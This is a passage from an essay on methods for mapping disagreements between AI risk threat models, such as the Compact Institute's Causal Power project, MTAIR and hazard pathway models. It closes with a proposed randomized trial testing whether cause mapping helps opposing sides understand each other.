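In August 2026 the Compact Institute, an AI policy organisation, proposed a project called Causal Power. Its plan is closer to established mapping practice than the earlier efforts because it would keep rival threat models apart. The institute calls each structure of causal pathways a "world model" and each way it could play out a "scenario", so the two endings of *AI 2027* are two scenarios within one world model. It plans to develop four or five world models with feedback from their authors, and to work in public with forecasters and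 subject specialists. It also wants to involve people from outside AI safety, such as labour organisers, who may know more about how workers lose their jobs.

The first step is to break each account into atomic claims. An atomic claim is the smallest statement that someone could dispute on its own. The institute's test is whether a person could give the claim a single level of confidence without having to accept some other claim as well. "Humans remain in the loop" fails this test, because it combines five claims:

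- A person has a place in the chain of decisions.
- That person receives the information needed to judge the decision.
- There is time to act before the decision takes effect.
- The person has the authority to refuse.
- A refusal makes a difference.

Splitting a broad concept such as "effective oversight" into five narrower claims is an improvement because it can show where people disagree. Two people who disagree about oversight might find that they disagree only about whether staff will have enough time. But multiplying the probabilities of the five claims as if they were independent could give too low a result, because a well-run organisation may tend to get all five right together. The institute recognises that mappers can split claims too far and plans to write about the problem.

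The second step is to rewrite claims so that events can settle them. For example, "AI can replace most human workers" becomes "Before 2030, will an AI system complete, without help, more than 80% of a named set of tasks that each take a human expert over a week?" Forecasters could answer that question, but it is not the same claim. Narayanan and Kapoor could expect AI to pass the test and still deny that it could replace most workers, because they think organisations take decades to adapt. Both sides might then give the same forecast, and the map would no longer show their disagreement. Mappers can avoid this by keeping the original claim on the map and treating the forecast as evidence about it.

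The institute would then link the claims into pathways, attach measurements that show which pathways the world seems to be following, and add policies that could interrupt them. It is using Radiant, a tool from the forecasting platform Metaculus that maps relationships between forecasts. A policy team could use the result to check whether a proposal that helps in one world model does harm in another.

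One of the proposal's example cruxes between *AI as Normal Technology* and *Gradual Disempowerment* is the claim that defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time. However, the explanation given for this crux is about the speed of adoption instead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption of AI lags behind innovation, while in *Gradual Disempowerment*, competitive pressure on states speeds adoption up.

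The claim does not seem to be a crux for Kulveit and colleagues. Even if they became convinced that defence would win, they could still expect firms to replace workers and states to live on taxes from AI profits, since neither requires an attack. Good defences might even encourage institutions to hand over more work to AI. Better candidates for a crux seem to be whether fast adoption makes institutions dependent on AI and whether people could then regain control from those institutions. Interviewing both sets of authors would be the obvious way to check.

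The institute describes its maps as working models that others should contest, and warns that "a clean set of causal pathways can imply more certainty than evidence supports". It also expects to miss some causal relationships and to draw others at the wrong level of detail. These warnings are sensible but do not replace a test of whether users become overconfident. So far, the institute has published a method and some illustrations, and has invited policymakers and forecasters to say whether the approach would be useful to them.

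### Pathway models of hazards

Risk modellers also draw causal diagrams of AI catastrophe, but mostly to show how harm could happen rather than where people disagree. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as combining scenario building (tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm) with risk estimation (judging how likely and severe each scenario is). They argue that estimates give an incomplete picture of the risk without scenarios, and that decisions involving trade-offs need estimates as well as scenarios.

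*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* mainly addresses the first task. For each of six risks, it identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, then presents a flowchart of an example scenario. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent and the consequence is mass injury and death. The flowcharts can help a company decide where to put safeguards. But they have no obvious place for a sceptic's account, because the sceptic's main claims are about why one step would not lead to the next.

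In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts. They focus on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on some kinds of loss of control. They find no consensus on which type of diagram suits which risk, and warn that results from different types are hard to compare. They also note that research on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves disagreement implicit in a narrative or a set of scenarios, rather than modelling it.

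Some newer methods collect numerical estimates from experts but do not necessarily preserve their disagreements. Jackson and colleagues describe one method that fits a curve to the experts' estimates and passes the uncertainty through the model by random draws. If one expert says 10% and another says 90%, the curve may look much like the curve for a panel whose members are all unsure. An official should respond differently to these two cases, because the two confident experts probably have reasons they could explain to each other. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

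SaferAI, a research organisation, models the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks by combining many small estimates. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader guessed that asking cybersecurity experts directly for the annual risk would produce better estimates. Jakub Krys, one of the modellers, replied that experts at their workshops had found narrower questions easier to answer. Defenders of the approach also argued that the explicit structure of a Bayesian network makes disagreements clear.

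The first reply offers useful experience, but easier questions do not guarantee a better total, because small errors can build up. The second is right about disagreements over probabilities but less convincing about disagreements over structure, which experts can express only if they are free to redraw the network. The modellers agreed that comparing the two ways of asking would be interesting.

### Which steps the projects skipped

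The table compares the efforts on the same points.

| Effort | Whose beliefs it records | Who chose the concepts | Do separate views survive? | Analysis | Evidence on its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and Shah's diagram | The field's, as two researchers understood them | Cottier and Shah | No | None | None reported |
| MTAIR's map | The literature's, as the team read it | The team, with experts' comments | Only as different values on one structure | Calculation planned | Readers' comments |
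| MTAIR's 2023 model | Those of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report | Carlsmith | Yes, for reviewers who accepted the six steps | Risk for each reviewer and the spread | A workshop discussion |
| AMTAIR | Those of a text's author, as a language model read them | The language model | Yes, one network per text | Probabilities and a sample policy | Accuracy checks, but no test with users |
| Causal Power | Those of several threat models' authors (planned) | The institute, with the authors (planned) | Yes (planned) | Example cruxes | None yet |
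| Hazard pathway models | The modellers', sometimes with an expert panel's | The modellers | Rarely | Ranges from flowcharts to full risk estimates | Experts' remarks |

Each project has done part of the work well. MTAIR paid close attention to vocabulary, AMTAIR made coding long texts fast enough to repeat, and Causal Power has a good way to split vague concepts. But none has interviewed people from opposed camps separately, let them correct their own maps and then compared the results. The adversarial collaboration brought opposed camps together but did not map their beliefs, and the podcast study compared separate arguments without consulting the speakers.

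One reason is the time it would take from experts, who, as *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* notes, are often the people whose time is most valuable. Another is that MTAIR and the risk modellers wanted a probability that decision makers could use, which is much easier to calculate from a single structure. Mappers might also reply that the leading authors have published their views at length, but the essays leave some important links unclear, such as whether Narayanan and Kapoor think faster deployment would strengthen or weaken oversight. Interviewing the three essays' lead authors would take days rather than months, so the time required is a weak excuse for leaving this out.

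The other missing step is to test mapping against unaided discussion. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a success in another field. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off the Santa Barbara coast. After modellers introduced a model that focused the talks on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, and California passed a law to allow it. This is encouraging, but there was no similar negotiation without a model to compare it with. The organisations also had to settle one practical question about platforms they could inspect, whereas the camps in the AI debate have no joint decision to make.

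### A trial that could fail

A trial could test whether mapping helps people understand why someone disagrees with them. Researchers could check the result the same week, without waiting for events to show who is right about AI. The main test of BARD recruited 256 people, and the same number would be enough for this trial.

The participants could be graduate students, engineers and policy staff who follow the AI debate. Half would think that slowing the deployment of AI makes a lasting loss of human control less likely, and half would think that it does not. Researchers would pair people from opposite sides at random, then randomly assign 64 pairs to mapping and 64 to discussion. Both conditions would take the same time:

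| Stage | Mapping pairs | Discussion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interviews, 45 minutes each | The interviewer draws a cause map, and the participant corrects it | The interviewer writes a summary, and the participant corrects it |
| Preparation by the facilitator, one hour | Match the concepts and find the links that would change someone's conclusion | List the points on which the two summaries conflict |
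| Joint session, 90 minutes | Discuss those links | Discuss those points |

The control condition has to be this demanding because a careful interview may help on its own. If the discussion pairs only chatted, a good result for mapping could come from the interviews rather than the maps. Each facilitator should lead equal numbers of mapping and discussion pairs, so that a talented facilitator does not give either condition an advantage.

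The main outcome would be how much participants improve at predicting their partner's answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about policies that the session did not cover. One question might be whether compulsory audits of AI systems would make a lasting loss of control less likely. Before the interviews, participants would answer the questions privately and predict their partner's answers, knowing only which side the partner was on. They would do both again after the joint session. Researchers should choose questions that divided people on the same side in a pilot, because otherwise participants could do well by relying on stereotypes.

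Researchers should also report the scores for questions on which the partners still disagree at the end, because someone who has adopted their partner's view can predict the partner's answers by repeating their own.

A second outcome would be whether each pair had found a crux. Each pair would name the claim that best explains their disagreement about slowing deployment. A week later, each person would say privately what they would think about slowing deployment if strong evidence showed the claim was true, and what they would think if it showed the claim was false. If neither person's answer would change, the pair has not found a crux. This measure is less reliable because people may misjudge how they would react to evidence.

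If the pairs' average improvement has a standard deviation of two questions, a trial with 64 pairs in each condition would have about an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of one question out of 20. A smaller advantage would hardly justify training people to draw maps.

The researchers should therefore announce in advance that mapping fails if the whole 95% interval for its advantage lies below one question. If the two conditions scored equally, the interval would run from about -0.7 to +0.7, and mapping would clearly fail. An interval from -0.2 to 1.2 would be inconclusive. Mapping would also fail if its pairs agreed more and enjoyed the session more but were no better at predicting each other.

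The interviews, preparation and joint sessions would take facilitators about 510 hours, or just over three weeks of full-time work for each of four people. Dropout, which also affected the BARD experiment, could be a bigger problem than the facilitators' workload. Fitting everything except the crux question into two visits, and paying participants on completion, should help reduce it.

This trial would not show whether mapping makes forecasts about AI more accurate. Testing that would take the larger experiment with forecasters. The trial's participants would also have less at stake than people who have defended a position in public for years. If mapping passed the trial, researchers could repeat the procedure with the people who wrote the three essays. They are too few for an experiment, but each could say whether their own map was right, and the others could try to predict that person's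 answers.
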